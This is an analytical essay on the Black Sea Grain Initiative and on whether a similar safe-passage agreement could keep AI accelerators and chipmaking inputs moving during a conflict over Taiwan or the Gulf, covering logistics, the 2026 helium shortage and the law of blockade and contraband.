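# The Black Sea Grain Initiative as a model for moving AI hardware through a conflict

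## What the grain agreement was and what it achieved

The Black Sea Grain Initiative was an agreement that let merchant ships carry grain out of three Ukrainian Black Sea ports during the war between Ukraine and Russia, on condition that inspectors from both sides could check the ships. The United Nations and Türkiye brokered it. Ukraine and Russia signed it in Istanbul on 22 July 2022, and it ended on 17 July 2023, when Russia refused to renew it again. It is an example of negotiated passage, in which the parties able to stop movement through a contested route agree to allow it on stated conditions.

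AI accelerators are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models; Nvidia's data-centre processors are the best known. Factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced accelerators, and a conflict there could hold up shipments much as the invasion of Ukraine held up wheat. Whether a similar agreement could keep the chips moving depends first on what the grain agreement did. It did less to lower food prices than UN statements at the time suggested.

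### How the ports closed

Ukraine and Russia both played a part in closing Ukraine's ports. On the day of the invasion, 24 February 2022, Ukraine's military suspended commercial shipping at its ports and Russia halted traffic in the adjoining Sea of Azov, according to Maritime Professional's *Ukraine Shuts Ports as Conflict Threatens Grain Supplies* (2022). Russian forces then attacked port infrastructure, and the Russian navy blockaded the sea lanes (Steinbach and Yildirim, *Grain Futures Market Response to the Black Sea Grain Initiative*, 2024). Mines meant to keep a Russian landing force away from Odesa also blocked the main approaches. About 2,000 seafarers on more than 90 ships could not leave, according to the UN's shipping agency, the IMO. Reopening the ports would require a Russian promise to hold fire and Ukrainian pilots who knew the way around the mines, so neither country could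 do it alone.

The ports were a chokepoint, a narrow or hard-to-replace part of a supply route that one party can close. Ukraine also had railways, roads and river ports on the Danube, but around 90 per cent of its grain exports had gone by sea in peacetime. The ITF (2022), a transport body linked to the OECD, calculated that sending grain through foreign ports added $150 or more a tonne, triple the average cost of shipping between continents. Countryman, Litvinov and colleagues (2024), in *Global economic effects of war-induced agricultural export declines from Ukraine*, put the cost of exporting a tonne at $30 to $40 before the war and about $200 at its peak in 2022. Roughly 20 million tonnes of grain piled up, and the prices Ukrainian farmers received fell by about half.

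The loss looked alarming abroad because Ukraine had supplied 18 per cent of the world's maize exports and 12 per cent of its wheat exports, according to the ITF, and some buyers depended on it far more heavily. Lebanon got 61.5 per cent of its imported wheat from Ukraine in 2020. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, bought more than half of its wheat there. In *Did Grain Futures Prices Overreact to the Russia-Ukraine War?*, Carter and Steinbach (2023) estimated that wheat futures (contracts for later delivery) rose 30 per cent above the level they would otherwise have had, and maize futures 10 per cent. They attribute the difference to a fear that Russia's wheat exports, the largest in the world, would stop too.

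### Who proposed it and what they signed

The idea for the agreement came from Richard Wilcox, an adviser to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a private mediation organisation based in Geneva. In March 2022 a Kenyan diplomat in Nairobi told him that the blockade was driving up food prices in the city. Wilcox drafted a concept note which, according to *Inside the UN's high-stakes deal to open Ukraine's grain corridor* (Lynch, 2022), proposed protected shipping lanes through the minefields and an assurance to Russia that Western powers would not hinder its own wheat and fertiliser exports. HD's director, David Harland, recounts in *Russia-Ukraine grain deals* that he passed the note to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, in late March.

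UN officials give HD less credit. Guterres's spokesman told Lynch that the UN had been discussing plans since early March and had drawn on several sources, and the IMO had its own corridor proposal. Harland is not a neutral source. Still, the UN brought two HD advisers into its negotiating teams, which it would have had little reason to do if HD's note had been just one of many it received.

Guterres raised the plan with Vladimir Putin in Moscow on 26 April, and then with Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv. On 10 May he set up two teams. Martin Griffiths, the UN's relief chief, handled the Ukrainian shipments, and Rebeca Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, handled Russia's food and fertiliser exports. Neither government had asked for the plan, and a senior Ukrainian official laughed when Harland first suggested it, about seven weeks into the war. According to Harland, both governments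 came round because countries whose goodwill they wanted put pressure on them. Macky Sall, then chair of the African Union, went to Moscow to press the case, the head of the World Trade Organization canvassed African leaders, and a statement by China's Wang Yi may have finally persuaded Russia.

The agreement, formally the UN's *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports*, is about two pages long. It allowed ships to carry grain, related foodstuffs and fertiliser out of Odesa, Chornomorsk and Pivdennyi (also called Yuzhny). These three ports had handled about 37 per cent of Ukraine's agricultural exports before the invasion, according to *Russia terminates the Black Sea Grain Initiative*, an analysis by the food-policy research institute IFPRI. The parties agreed not to attack the ships or port facilities taking part. A Joint Coordination Centre (JCC)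 in Istanbul, with staff from Ukraine, Russia, Türkiye and the UN, would register, schedule and inspect the ships. The agreement would last 120 days and renew automatically for another 120 unless a party gave notice to end or change it.

The agreement set no penalty for breaking its terms. PA-X's *Initiative on the Safe Transportation of Grain and Foodstuffs from Ukrainian Ports* (2022), its entry in a database of peace agreements, lists no enforcement mechanism. Ukraine and Russia appear to have signed separate copies. Global Issues' *Black Sea grain exports deal ‘a beacon of hope’ amid Ukraine war* (2022) describes their ministers sitting at opposite ends of the table at the ceremony, with Guterres and Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, between them. On the same day, the UN promised in a memorandum signed with Russia to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets.

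The Joint Coordination Centre (JCC) opened on 27 July 2022, and the first ship sailed on 1 August. Russia suspended its participation on 29 October and resumed it on 2 November. On 18 November the parties extended the agreement for 120 days. Russia would accept only 60 more days in March 2023 and another 60 in May, and the agreement expired on 17 July.

### What it moved

The UN's final count (2023) was 32.9 million tonnes of cargo, which 730 ships carried on 1,004 voyages to 45 countries on three continents. Maize made up 16.8 million tonnes and wheat 8.9 million. Monthly shipments peaked early, at 4.2 million tonnes in October 2022, and had fallen to 1.3 million in May 2023 as inspections slowed. The agreement also allowed fertiliser exports, but none were shipped under it.

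The corridor carried a large volume of farm goods that had no other way out of Ukraine. By Countryman and colleagues' figures, Ukraine exported 65.1 million tonnes by all routes between August 2022 and July 2023, about half of it through the corridor. Most of the rest went by the Solidarity Lanes, the road, rail and Danube routes that the European Union began to organise in May 2022. IFPRI estimated that these routes carried 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes a month, and when the agreement ended it doubted that they could soon absorb much more. Export costs stayed above peacetime levels even with the corridor open. Countryman and colleagues found that exporting a tonne still cost $125 to $150 in October 2022, when traffic was at its height, and they attribute part of the expense to slow inspections and Russia's repeated threats to leave the agreement.

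Most of the food went to wealthier countries. High-income countries took about 44 per cent of the tonnage, upper-middle-income countries 37 per cent, lower-middle-income countries 17 per cent and low-income countries around 2.5 per cent. China was the largest buyer with nearly 8 million tonnes, followed by Spain with about 6 million and Türkiye with 3.2 million. Putin complained in September 2022 that less than 5 per cent was reaching the neediest countries. He was correct on the UN's income groups, although buyers may process a cargo and re-export it from its first port of call, according to the UN's *Vessel Movements* page. His complaint was weaker as a charge of bad faith, because the agreement set no rule about destinations and commercial traders did most of the buying.

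Published figures for the share of exports that went to developing countries vary with how China is classified. The Council of the EU's *Ukrainian grain exports explained* reports that 51 per cent of the maize went to developing countries. IFPRI, which groups China with developed countries, reports that 83 per cent went to developed countries. China's 5.8 million tonnes of maize account for almost all of the difference. Both sources put the developing countries' share of wheat at about 65 per cent.

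The World Food Programme shipped 725,000 tonnes of wheat through the corridor for people in Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. This was 8 per cent of the corridor's wheat and a little over 2 per cent of its total cargo. The route was still important to the agency, which by July 2023 was buying 80 per cent of its wheat from Ukraine, up from half before the war.

Africa received 2.6 million tonnes of Ukrainian wheat during the agreement, down from 8.4 million in the year from August 2020. Countryman and colleagues found no drop in African countries' total wheat imports, because other exporters had supplied more. IFPRI did find a decline in sub-Saharan Africa, but expected the end of the agreement to affect the region mainly through world prices and only slightly through lost shipments. The surest beneficiary was Ukraine, which emptied its silos and, by Harland's estimate,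 earned about €10 billion.

### What it did to food prices

The figure UN officials quoted most often was the fall in the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's food price index, which by June 2023 was more than 23 per cent below its March 2022 peak. About half of that fall came before the first ship sailed, which weakens the case for crediting the corridor. Global Issues' *One year of the Black Sea Initiative* reports that the index was at 140.6 points in July 2022 and 122.3 in June 2023, and a 23 per cent fall implies a peak of about 159.

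Several other things were pushing prices down. The Solidarity Lanes opened in May 2022, and grain prices began to drop around then. Growing conditions were good in other exporting regions, and world stocks were fairly high. Traders had feared in February that they would lose Russian wheat, but Russia kept exporting it, and the country's grain exports reached a record in the 2022/23 season.

Economists disagree about how much the agreement itself contributed. *Economic impacts of the Black Sea Grain Initiative* (Poursina, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) credits it with the largest effect. The paper estimates that the agreement cut world wheat prices by 7.9 per cent and so offset about $21.5 billion of the $116 billion that the invasion had cost buyers and sellers in the wheat and maize markets. It finds no meaningful effect on maize, which made up half of the ships' cargo.

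Steinbach and Yildirim used an event study, which compares actual prices with an estimate of what they would have been without the agreement. They based the estimate on futures prices from the earlier years that best matched the weeks before the agreement. Over the six weeks after it took effect, wheat prices were 4.2 per cent lower than expected and maize prices 7.8 per cent higher. More maize on the market should not make maize more expensive, so something else was evidently affecting its price. They also ran the test on 2007, when there was no agreement, and found differences of 5.4 per cent for maize and 2.1 per cent for wheat. Neither was statistically significant, but they give a sense of how large an apparent effect chance alone can produce.

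An earlier paper, *Agricultural commodity markets in the wake of the black sea grain initiative* (Goyal and Steinbach, 2023), rejects the view that the agreement was critical to lowering prices, since futures had been falling since May. But talks were under way that spring, and traders who expected them to succeed would have marked prices down in advance. Part of the agreement's effect may therefore be in the earlier decline, where an event study centred on July cannot separate it from the effect of the Solidarity Lanes. Steinbach and Yildirim think that traders did anticipate the agreement. *Short‐term market impact of Black Sea Grain Initiative on four grain markets* (Martins, 2024) did find statistically significant price falls around the signing, the first sailing and the extensions, and a rise when Russia let the agreement lapse.

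That rise did not last. IFPRI reports that wheat futures jumped on the announcement of 17 July 2023 but closed below the previous day's level. They had their largest one-day gain since February 2022 the following day, when Russian missiles hit grain-handling facilities. Steinbach and Yildirim, in *Agricultural Commodity Market Response to Russia’s Withdrawal from the Grain Deal*, measured a rise of 1.1 per cent in farm futures over the first seven trading days, too small to distinguish from chance. Prices fell back once it was clear that the Danube ports could keep working.

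The agreement probably lowered wheat prices by a single-digit percentage and had little effect on maize prices. Most of the fall in food prices probably had other causes.

### The question for AI hardware

Russia gave up less leverage by letting the grain ships through than people assumed in the panic of early 2022, because farmers elsewhere could grow more grain and trucks and barges could carry some of Ukraine's. That may be part of why Russia agreed. It may also have agreed because importing countries pressed it to, or because an inspector can look into a ship's hold and see whether it contains wheat. Whether the agreement is a useful model for AI hardware depends on which features made it work and whether AI hardware shares them.

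## Which AI hardware shipments would need safe passage

The grain agreement covered a short list of farm goods leaving three ports, but a similar agreement for AI hardware would have to cover traffic in both directions. Finished accelerators leave Taiwan in a few planeloads a day, while the factories that make them need steady deliveries of memory chips, gases, chemicals, machine parts and fuel, much of it by ship. If an agreement covered only the finished accelerators, production would stop once the factories ran out of these supplies.

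### From wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator begins as a silicon wafer, a thin disc on which a factory prints many copies of a processor. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures all of Nvidia's data-centre processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. It does most of this work in Taiwan. It has also begun making Nvidia chips in Arizona, but at first it had no plant there for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so it had to ship the Arizona wafers to Taiwan.

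Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Most of the world's supply comes from South Korea, made by SK Hynix and Samsung, and most of the rest comes from Micron, an American company with memory plants in Taiwan and Japan.

Server makers then mount the packaged processors on trays and slide the trays into a rack, a cabinet about 2.3 metres tall whose processors work together as one computer. Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia says Taiwan's leading server makers are building and shipping it. Several of them also assemble servers in Mexico and the United States, and Nvidia says the rack's supply chain includes more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. A war almost anywhere could interrupt part of that chain, but a war in Taiwan would interrupt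 chipmaking, packaging and much of the assembly at once.

It would also strand much of South Korea's output. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that memory accounts for $2.0 million of the rack's cost. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* gives memory's share as 26 per cent of the total, up from 9 per cent in the previous generation. Some of this memory is the ordinary kind used by general-purpose processors, but much of it is HBM that has to reach Taiwan before TSMC can finish an accelerator.

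Companies usually fly the processors, the HBM and the filled trays because a delay costs them more than the freight does. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) estimates that one installed rack depreciates by $95,000 to $158,000 a month, so the owner would lose roughly $65,000 to $110,000 during three weeks on a ship. Flying the same rack would cost about $18,000, even at a high rate of $10 a kilogram. Ships make more sense for empty cabinets and for power and cooling equipment, which are heavy and hold their value longer.

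### How much would have to fly

Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of the outbound traffic. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Data Gravity reviewed recent purchase orders for the GB300 NVL72, the rack that preceded Vera Rubin, and found a price of just under $5.0 million. Each rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes in its crate. If all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from these racks, the company would have sold about 21,500 of them in the quarter, weighing about 39,000 tonnes in total.

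A large freighter such as the Boeing 777F can carry about 100 tonnes, so the quarter's racks would fill about 390 flights, or a little over four a day. Each flight would carry 55 racks, together worth about $275 million.

The average voyage under the grain agreement carried about 33,000 tonnes, so three months of Nvidia's racks weigh only slightly more than one shipload of grain. At $300 a tonne, that grain would be worth about $10 million, while the same weight of racks would be worth about $90 billion. The grain corridor averaged about three voyages a day, which is similar to the number of departures for the racks.

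The estimate changes with the type of rack and with how much of it has to fly:

| Shipment | Value per rack | Weight per rack | Tonnes a quarter | Flights a day | Value per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 racks, crated | $5.0 million | 1.8 tonnes | 39,000 | 4.3 | $275 million |
| GB300 trays only, unpacked | $4.6 million | 0.68 tonnes | 14,500 | 1.6 | $680 million |
| Vera Rubin racks | $7.8 million | 1.8 tonnes | 25,000 | 2.7 | $430 million |

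The Vera Rubin row uses Morgan Stanley's cost estimate and a weight of "nearly two tons" from Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*, taken here as American tons. Mujtaba also cites a warning from the research firm Bernstein that these racks could reach $9.1 million, which would reduce the traffic to about 2.4 flights a day. As Vera Rubin replaces the older racks, shipments will weigh less per dollar of revenue.

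The row for trays uses the weights Lenovo publishes for its version of the GB300 rack. It has 18 compute trays of 29 kilograms each, which hold the accelerators, and nine switch trays of 17 kilograms each, which connect them. Together the trays weigh 675 kilograms, little more than a third of the weight of the crated rack, but they account for about 92 per cent of its value by Data Gravity's figures. In a crisis, companies could fly out only the trays and build the rest of the rack at the destination. Lenovo already sells single trays in their own packaging as spares. However, it tests its liquid-cooled systems as complete racks before they leave the factory, so someone would have to do that testing elsewhere.

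Several assumptions could change these numbers. Nvidia also sells smaller servers and separate network equipment, which have different prices and weights. The $5.0 million price comes from small orders. Cloud companies that buy in bulk pay less, which would mean more racks for the same revenue. Press reports give a higher price of $6 million to $6.5 million, which would mean fewer. Nvidia receives only the part of the price that pays for its own components, and allowing for that raises the estimate to about 23,400 racks and 4.7 flights a day.

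A rack is too tall for a freighter's lower hold, so an aircraft loaded only with racks would probably carry less than 100 tonnes. Even if the aircraft flew half full, fewer than ten flights a day would be enough. Other companies' accelerators, such as Google's and AMD's, would add to the traffic, while racks assembled in Mexico or Texas would reduce the weight leaving Taiwan. These corrections don't change the scale of the traffic, and a handful of cargo flights a day from a single airport could carry the world's supply of Nvidia accelerators.

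### What has to come in

The inbound goods are harder to deal with because they are more varied and some are much heavier. Blank wafers come mainly from Japan, where the two largest producers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are based, although Taiwan's GlobalWafers makes some on the island. Japanese firms also dominate the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that factories use to transfer a circuit pattern to the wafer. Photoresist keeps for only months, so a factory cannot stockpile enough for a long war.

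Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, and one machine can fill three Boeing 747 freighters. A factory can wait months for a new machine, but not for a spare part when an existing machine breaks down, and it may also need a foreign engineer to fit the part. A cargo list would therefore have to allow small, urgent and unpredictable shipments, and perhaps passengers.

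Chipmakers also depend on several gases. Before 2022 Ukraine was a leading source of purified neon, which goes into the lasers of older lithography machines. One of the country's two main producers was in Odesa. The grain agreement reopened Odesa's port but did not cover neon.

Fuel is by far the largest input by weight. Taiwan generates roughly four-fifths of its electricity from gas and coal and imports nearly all of both. It imports more than 20 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a year. One tanker holds about 70,000 tonnes, almost twice the weight of all the Nvidia racks in a quarter. Chip factories draw electricity from the same grid as homes, hospitals and military bases, so negotiators could not easily let in fuel for TSMC alone. An agreement that kept the factories running would also supply much of the island, and a state blockading Taiwan might refuse it for that reason.

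| Goods | Usual direction | Usual transport |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and filled trays | Out of Taiwan, to assembly plants and data centres | Air |
| Complete racks | Out of Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | Mostly air or road |
| Cabinets, power and cooling equipment | From many countries to data centres | Mostly sea |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea to Taiwan | Air |
| Blank wafers and chemicals | Japan and others to Taiwan and South Korea | Sea, with some air |
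| Helium | Qatar, the United States and others to East Asia | Sea, in insulated containers |
| Lithography machines and spare parts | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States to Taiwan and South Korea | Mostly air |
| Gas and coal for power stations | Australia, Qatar, Indonesia and others to Taiwan | Sea |

Only the first row and part of the second list finished computing hardware leaving Taiwan. Most of the other rows list supplies for the factories. Some containers also have to make the return trip. A helium supplier, for example, needs its empty containers back before it can send more helium.

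### The helium shortage of 2026

Chipmakers lost a large part of their supply of one of these inputs, helium, in 2026. Helium carries heat away from wafers. During etching, for example, factories inject it between the wafer and its holder, as TrendForce's *Under Qatar's Shadow* (2026) explains. Factories also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive gases. No other gas does these jobs at a reasonable price. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), a physicist said that neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much.

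Helium comes mostly from natural gas, so countries with large gas industries supply most of it. Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025, 63 million of 190 million cubic metres, according to Tom's Hardware. On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, the industrial city where state-owned QatarEnergy liquefies gas and extracts helium. QatarEnergy stopped production there and on 2 March declared force majeure, a legal notice that excuses a supplier from its contracts. Iran also blocked exports by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. About 200 specialised helium containers were stuck near the strait.

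East Asia's chipmakers appeared badly exposed. South Korea bought 64.7 per cent of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025. Published figures for Taiwan conflict. TrendForce, relying on Taiwanese press reports, puts Qatar's share at about 30 per cent. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) gives nearly 88 per cent for 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. Hsiao's figure is for imports of rare gases, a broader category than helium, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all. If the higher figure is nearer the truth, Taiwan had to replace almost all of its imported helium.

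Around the end of March, Tom's Hardware wrote that chip factories were weeks away from feeling the helium shortage. This was reasonable, because liquid helium slowly warms and escapes, so suppliers usually have to move it within 45 days, and one consultant estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. Helium prices had risen by 40 to 100 per cent, and some analysts cited by TrendForce warned that they could reach four times their pre-war level. A Bloomberg analyst expected that chipmakers might have to favour AI chips over less profitable ones, which suggests that accelerators would have been among the last products to suffer.

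The stoppages did not happen. In mid-May Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the shortage to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of the year. Hutcheson had predicted in March that the industry would cope, but ten weeks was too short to prove it, since some companies were still using stockpiles. Later reports are better evidence. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, reported at the end of July that factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. In November Marketplace reported that about 30 per cent of world supply had been cut off since the start of the war, and a chemist it interviewed had not heard of any plant closing.

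The industry's stockpiles gave it time. TSMC had more than two months' supply of helium and other materials, and Samsung and SK Hynix had about six months' supply of helium, according to press reports that TrendForce collected. Both figures are above the consultant's six weeks, possibly because the companies counted gas that their suppliers held for them.

Recycling made the stocks last longer. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses. Raising recovery from 80 to 90 per cent halves the helium a factory has to buy, from a fifth of what it uses to a tenth. Samsung had installed its recycling system on only selected lines, and it expected to cut its total helium use by about 18.6 per cent a year if it extended the system to all of them.

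Suppliers also put semiconductor companies ahead of most other customers in a shortage, according to the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, cited by Tom's Hardware. Some of the missing third therefore came out of other industries' allocations. Still, one of the three suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, restricted its deliveries.

The largest adjustment was a switch to American suppliers. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for all three countries. Tom's Hardware had doubted that American producers could quickly make up much of the loss, because the United States uses most of its own output. American producers evidently supplied enough for the chip factories, which need far less than the whole market. Wang warns that the switch has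 created a new dependence on one country.

### How much of the loss safe passage could cure

An agreement on safe passage can restore blocked shipments, but not output lost to a damaged plant. QatarEnergy's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the missing helium fell into each category. Qatar normally supplies 33 per cent of the world's helium. The company said that the damage would reduce its annual helium exports by 14 per cent, which is about 9 million cubic metres, or less than 5 per cent of world output. The undamaged part of Ras Laffan could therefore, in principle, have produced and shipped most of the missing helium, about 28 per cent of world output, if the fighting had stopped and the strait had been open.

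The damage will also outlast the closure. Ships could begin to move within days of an agreement, but QatarEnergy said that the attacks had damaged 17 per cent of its LNG export capacity and that full recovery would take three to five years.

Letting helium containers through the strait would not have restored even the recoverable part of the helium supply. Ras Laffan produces helium as a by-product of liquefying natural gas, and the plant has to stop if tankers don't collect the LNG before its storage tanks fill. Passage for helium therefore requires passage for LNG, a far larger trade and a far more valuable bargaining chip for Iran. Any UN plan for Hormuz that exempted only a few industrial goods would face the same difficulty.

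The 200 containers near the strait would have helped only briefly. A standard container holds liquid helium equivalent to roughly 30,000 cubic metres of gas. If all 200 were full, they held about 6 million cubic metres, or five weeks of Qatar's normal production. They would also have had to leave quickly, before the helium boiled off. The grain negotiation took almost three months from Guterres's visit to Moscow to the signing, and the helium would not have lasted that long.

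Some of the shortage came from export restrictions imposed by governments that were not blocking any route. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April to protect its own supply (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China announced a temporary export ban on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets as a sign that Beijing did not expect the danger to supply to pass soon. The ban probably removed little helium from the world market, since Tom's Hardware puts China's annual capacity for the purest grade at about 1.2 million cubic metres, less than 1 per cent of world helium production. An agreement with Iran would not have affected either country's restrictions. Euronews' *US designates helium as critical material as Europe faces supply squeeze* (2026) lists them alongside the war as causes of the squeeze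 on Europe's helium supply in October.

The United States responded that month by adding helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. It had sold its national helium system, including the reserve in Texas, to the gas company Messer only two years earlier. New production will take time, so the measure would help little in a sudden crisis.

The 2026 helium shortage suggests that TSMC can cope with losing one supplier, but it is much less reassuring about a blockade of Taiwan. Qatar was cut off and Taiwan was not, so TSMC could replace Qatari helium with American helium. A blockade of Taiwan would stop helium from every country, along with wafers, chemicals, spare parts and HBM. Recycling and stocks would still help, but Taiwan would probably run short of natural gas for its power stations before TSMC ran short of helium.

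### Hardware bound for the Gulf

The war over Iran also threatened AI hardware travelling towards the conflict. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building large data centres, which need accelerators from the same factories in Taiwan. Early in March 2026, South Korea's chip industry was already worried about the effect on data centres in the Middle East, according to a Reuters report cited by Marketplace. It is unclear how many deliveries the war delayed, or for how long. Export controls also limit what Gulf buyers can receive, so a late shipment is not necessarily due to the fighting.

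The accelerators themselves could be flown in, so they would not need the Strait of Hormuz. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre allow for 40,000 Rubin processors, which would fill about 556 racks. At 1.8 tonnes each, the racks would weigh about 1,000 tonnes in total, enough to fill ten cargo planes. Stargate UAE, a site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and others, has a planned capacity of one gigawatt. Equipping it at the same density would take about 100 flights, which operators could spread over many months. They could also fly the racks to an airport in a safer part of the region and truck them the rest of the way.

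Transformers, generators, cooling plant and building materials are more exposed to a closed strait because they are too heavy or bulky to fly in quantity. Ships can unload them at ports outside the strait, such as Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman or Jeddah on the Red Sea, and trucks can carry them the rest of the way. This adds cost and delay, and it works only while those ports and roads are safe. A data centre cannot run its accelerators without transformers, so ordinary electrical equipment may be the most urgent cargo to protect for a Gulf site.

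## What the law of war already permits and forbids

Some AI hardware might need no special agreement if the law of war already obliged the warring states to let it through. An agreement would have to secure passage for any hardware those states may lawfully stop.

Most of the rules are customary, and lawyers look them up in two expert manuals, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) and the US Naval War College's *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023; second edition 2025). Neither binds any government, and they differ in places, including on the humanitarian duties of a blockading state and the grounds for searching a ship (Fink 2025).

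### Blockade and contraband

A belligerent can stop trade in two main ways. A blockade closes an enemy coast to all vessels or aircraft, whatever they carry. Contraband control stops only goods that may be used in war and are bound for enemy-controlled territory. The comparison below follows the San Remo Manual and Raina's *Global Blockades and Unlimited Contraband Lists under the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026).

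| | Blockade | Contraband control |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Into and out of enemy territory | Into enemy territory only |
| Cargo | Everything, with humanitarian exceptions | Goods on a published, reasonably specific list |
| Place | At or near the blockaded area | Anywhere outside neutral territory |
| Continuity | Must be continuous | Can be intermittent |
| Treatment of neutral states | Must apply to all flags alike | Depends on where the cargo is going |

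Finished accelerators mostly travel out of Taiwan, so a state that wanted to stop them would normally need a blockade. It could stop helium, wafers and machines on their way in either by blockade or by seizing them as contraband.

A state that blockades a coast must tell other governments when the blockade starts, how long it will last and what area it covers, and must give neutral ships time to leave. When the United States mined Haiphong and ten other North Vietnamese harbours in May 1972, it kept the mines inactive for three days so that ships could leave. The blockading forces must also be strong enough to make it dangerous to get through.

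Russia never met these conditions in the Black Sea, according to *Russia-Ukraine War at Sea* (2023), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. Russia announced closed areas but did not declare a blockade, and on 30 July 2023 six cargo ships sailed for a Ukrainian port on the Danube despite its warnings. If this analysis is correct, Russia had no clear legal right to stop grain leaving Odesa, because outbound grain was not contraband and there was no blockade to breach. Mines and the risk of attack still kept the ships in port.

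Belligerents look for contraband through visit and search, in which a warship stops a merchant ship outside neutral waters, examines its papers and cargo, and may capture it if it is carrying contraband. A court then decides whether the captor can keep what it took. The San Remo Manual requires reasonable grounds for suspicion before a search. The Newport Manual, as the Lieber Institute summarises it, lets a warship search any merchant ship to find out what it carries, although navies normally act on suspicion.

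On 13 August 2023, off the coast of Bulgaria, a Russian patrol ship fired warning shots at the *Sukru Okan*, a cargo ship bound for Ukraine. The Russians boarded and searched it, found no contraband and let it go. Ukraine called the boarding a gross violation of international law, but the Lieber Institute considers it a lawful search.

Both sides in a war have these powers under the San Remo Manual, whoever started it. But Raina considers it an open question whether an aggressor can claim them.

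### Food, medicine and electronics

Food has some protection from these powers. *International Humanitarian Law and Russia's Termination of the Black Sea Grain Initiative* (Dannenbaum, 2023) explains that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. The San Remo Manual also forbids a blockade if its sole purpose is to starve civilians, or if the harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If civilians under blockade run short of food or other essentials, the blockading state must let supplies in. It may search them first, and a neutral state or an impartial humanitarian organisation must supervise their distribution. The blockading state must let medical supplies through whether or not there is a shortage.

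The Newport Manual gives food shipments less protection. James Kraska, one of its authors, writes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that, under the new edition, customary law does not require a blockading state to let food through. At most, it bars the state from arbitrarily refusing a relief shipment from a qualified humanitarian organisation.

Even the San Remo rule would not have covered Ukraine's grain, because it protects food going in to people under blockade and the grain was going out to buyers in other countries. Ukraine had to bargain for its grain exports, just as Taiwan would have to bargain for its accelerators. The moral appeal of food, which chips lack, probably helped the diplomats, but it gave the grain no right of passage.

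Electronics have no comparable protection in either direction. The San Remo Manual's minimum list of "free goods", which a belligerent may never treat as contraband, includes medical articles, clothing, essential food and parcels for prisoners of war. A hospital scanner would qualify, but an AI accelerator would not, even if a hospital had ordered it, because the medical exemption covers only articles intended exclusively for treating the sick and wounded. Fuel for power stations has the best humanitarian claim of any input to chipmaking, since it also keeps hospitals running.

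Governments put electronics on contraband lists. The United States began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April 2026 and published a contraband list three days later. According to gCaptain's *U.S. Expands Iran Blockade with Global Boarding Powers, Broad Contraband Crackdown*, the list names machine tools, manufacturing equipment and "dual-use electronics and components". US forces may seize these goods if the circumstances point to military use. Lloyd's List judged this amounted to a total maritime embargo.

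US forces enforced less than the contraband list covered. By 29 May they had turned back 115 ships at the blockade and let through 26 carrying humanitarian aid, but Raina found that in the list's first seven weeks they had not seized any vessel specifically for carrying contraband. He also rejects US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's claim that the blockade had gone "global", arguing that a belligerent may enforce a contraband list worldwide but not a blockade.

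### The dispute over exports

Blockade is the accepted way to stop an enemy's exports, but the United States, in its military manuals, also claims the right to attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, not just those that help it fight. Oil is the usual example. Oil sales pay for weapons, so on this view tankers and oil terminals are lawful targets.

The Lieber Institute points out that the same argument would also apply to Ukraine's farm exports, which earned $27.8 billion in 2021, or 41 per cent of the country's export revenue. The US State Department nevertheless condemned Russia for destroying Ukrainian grain facilities.

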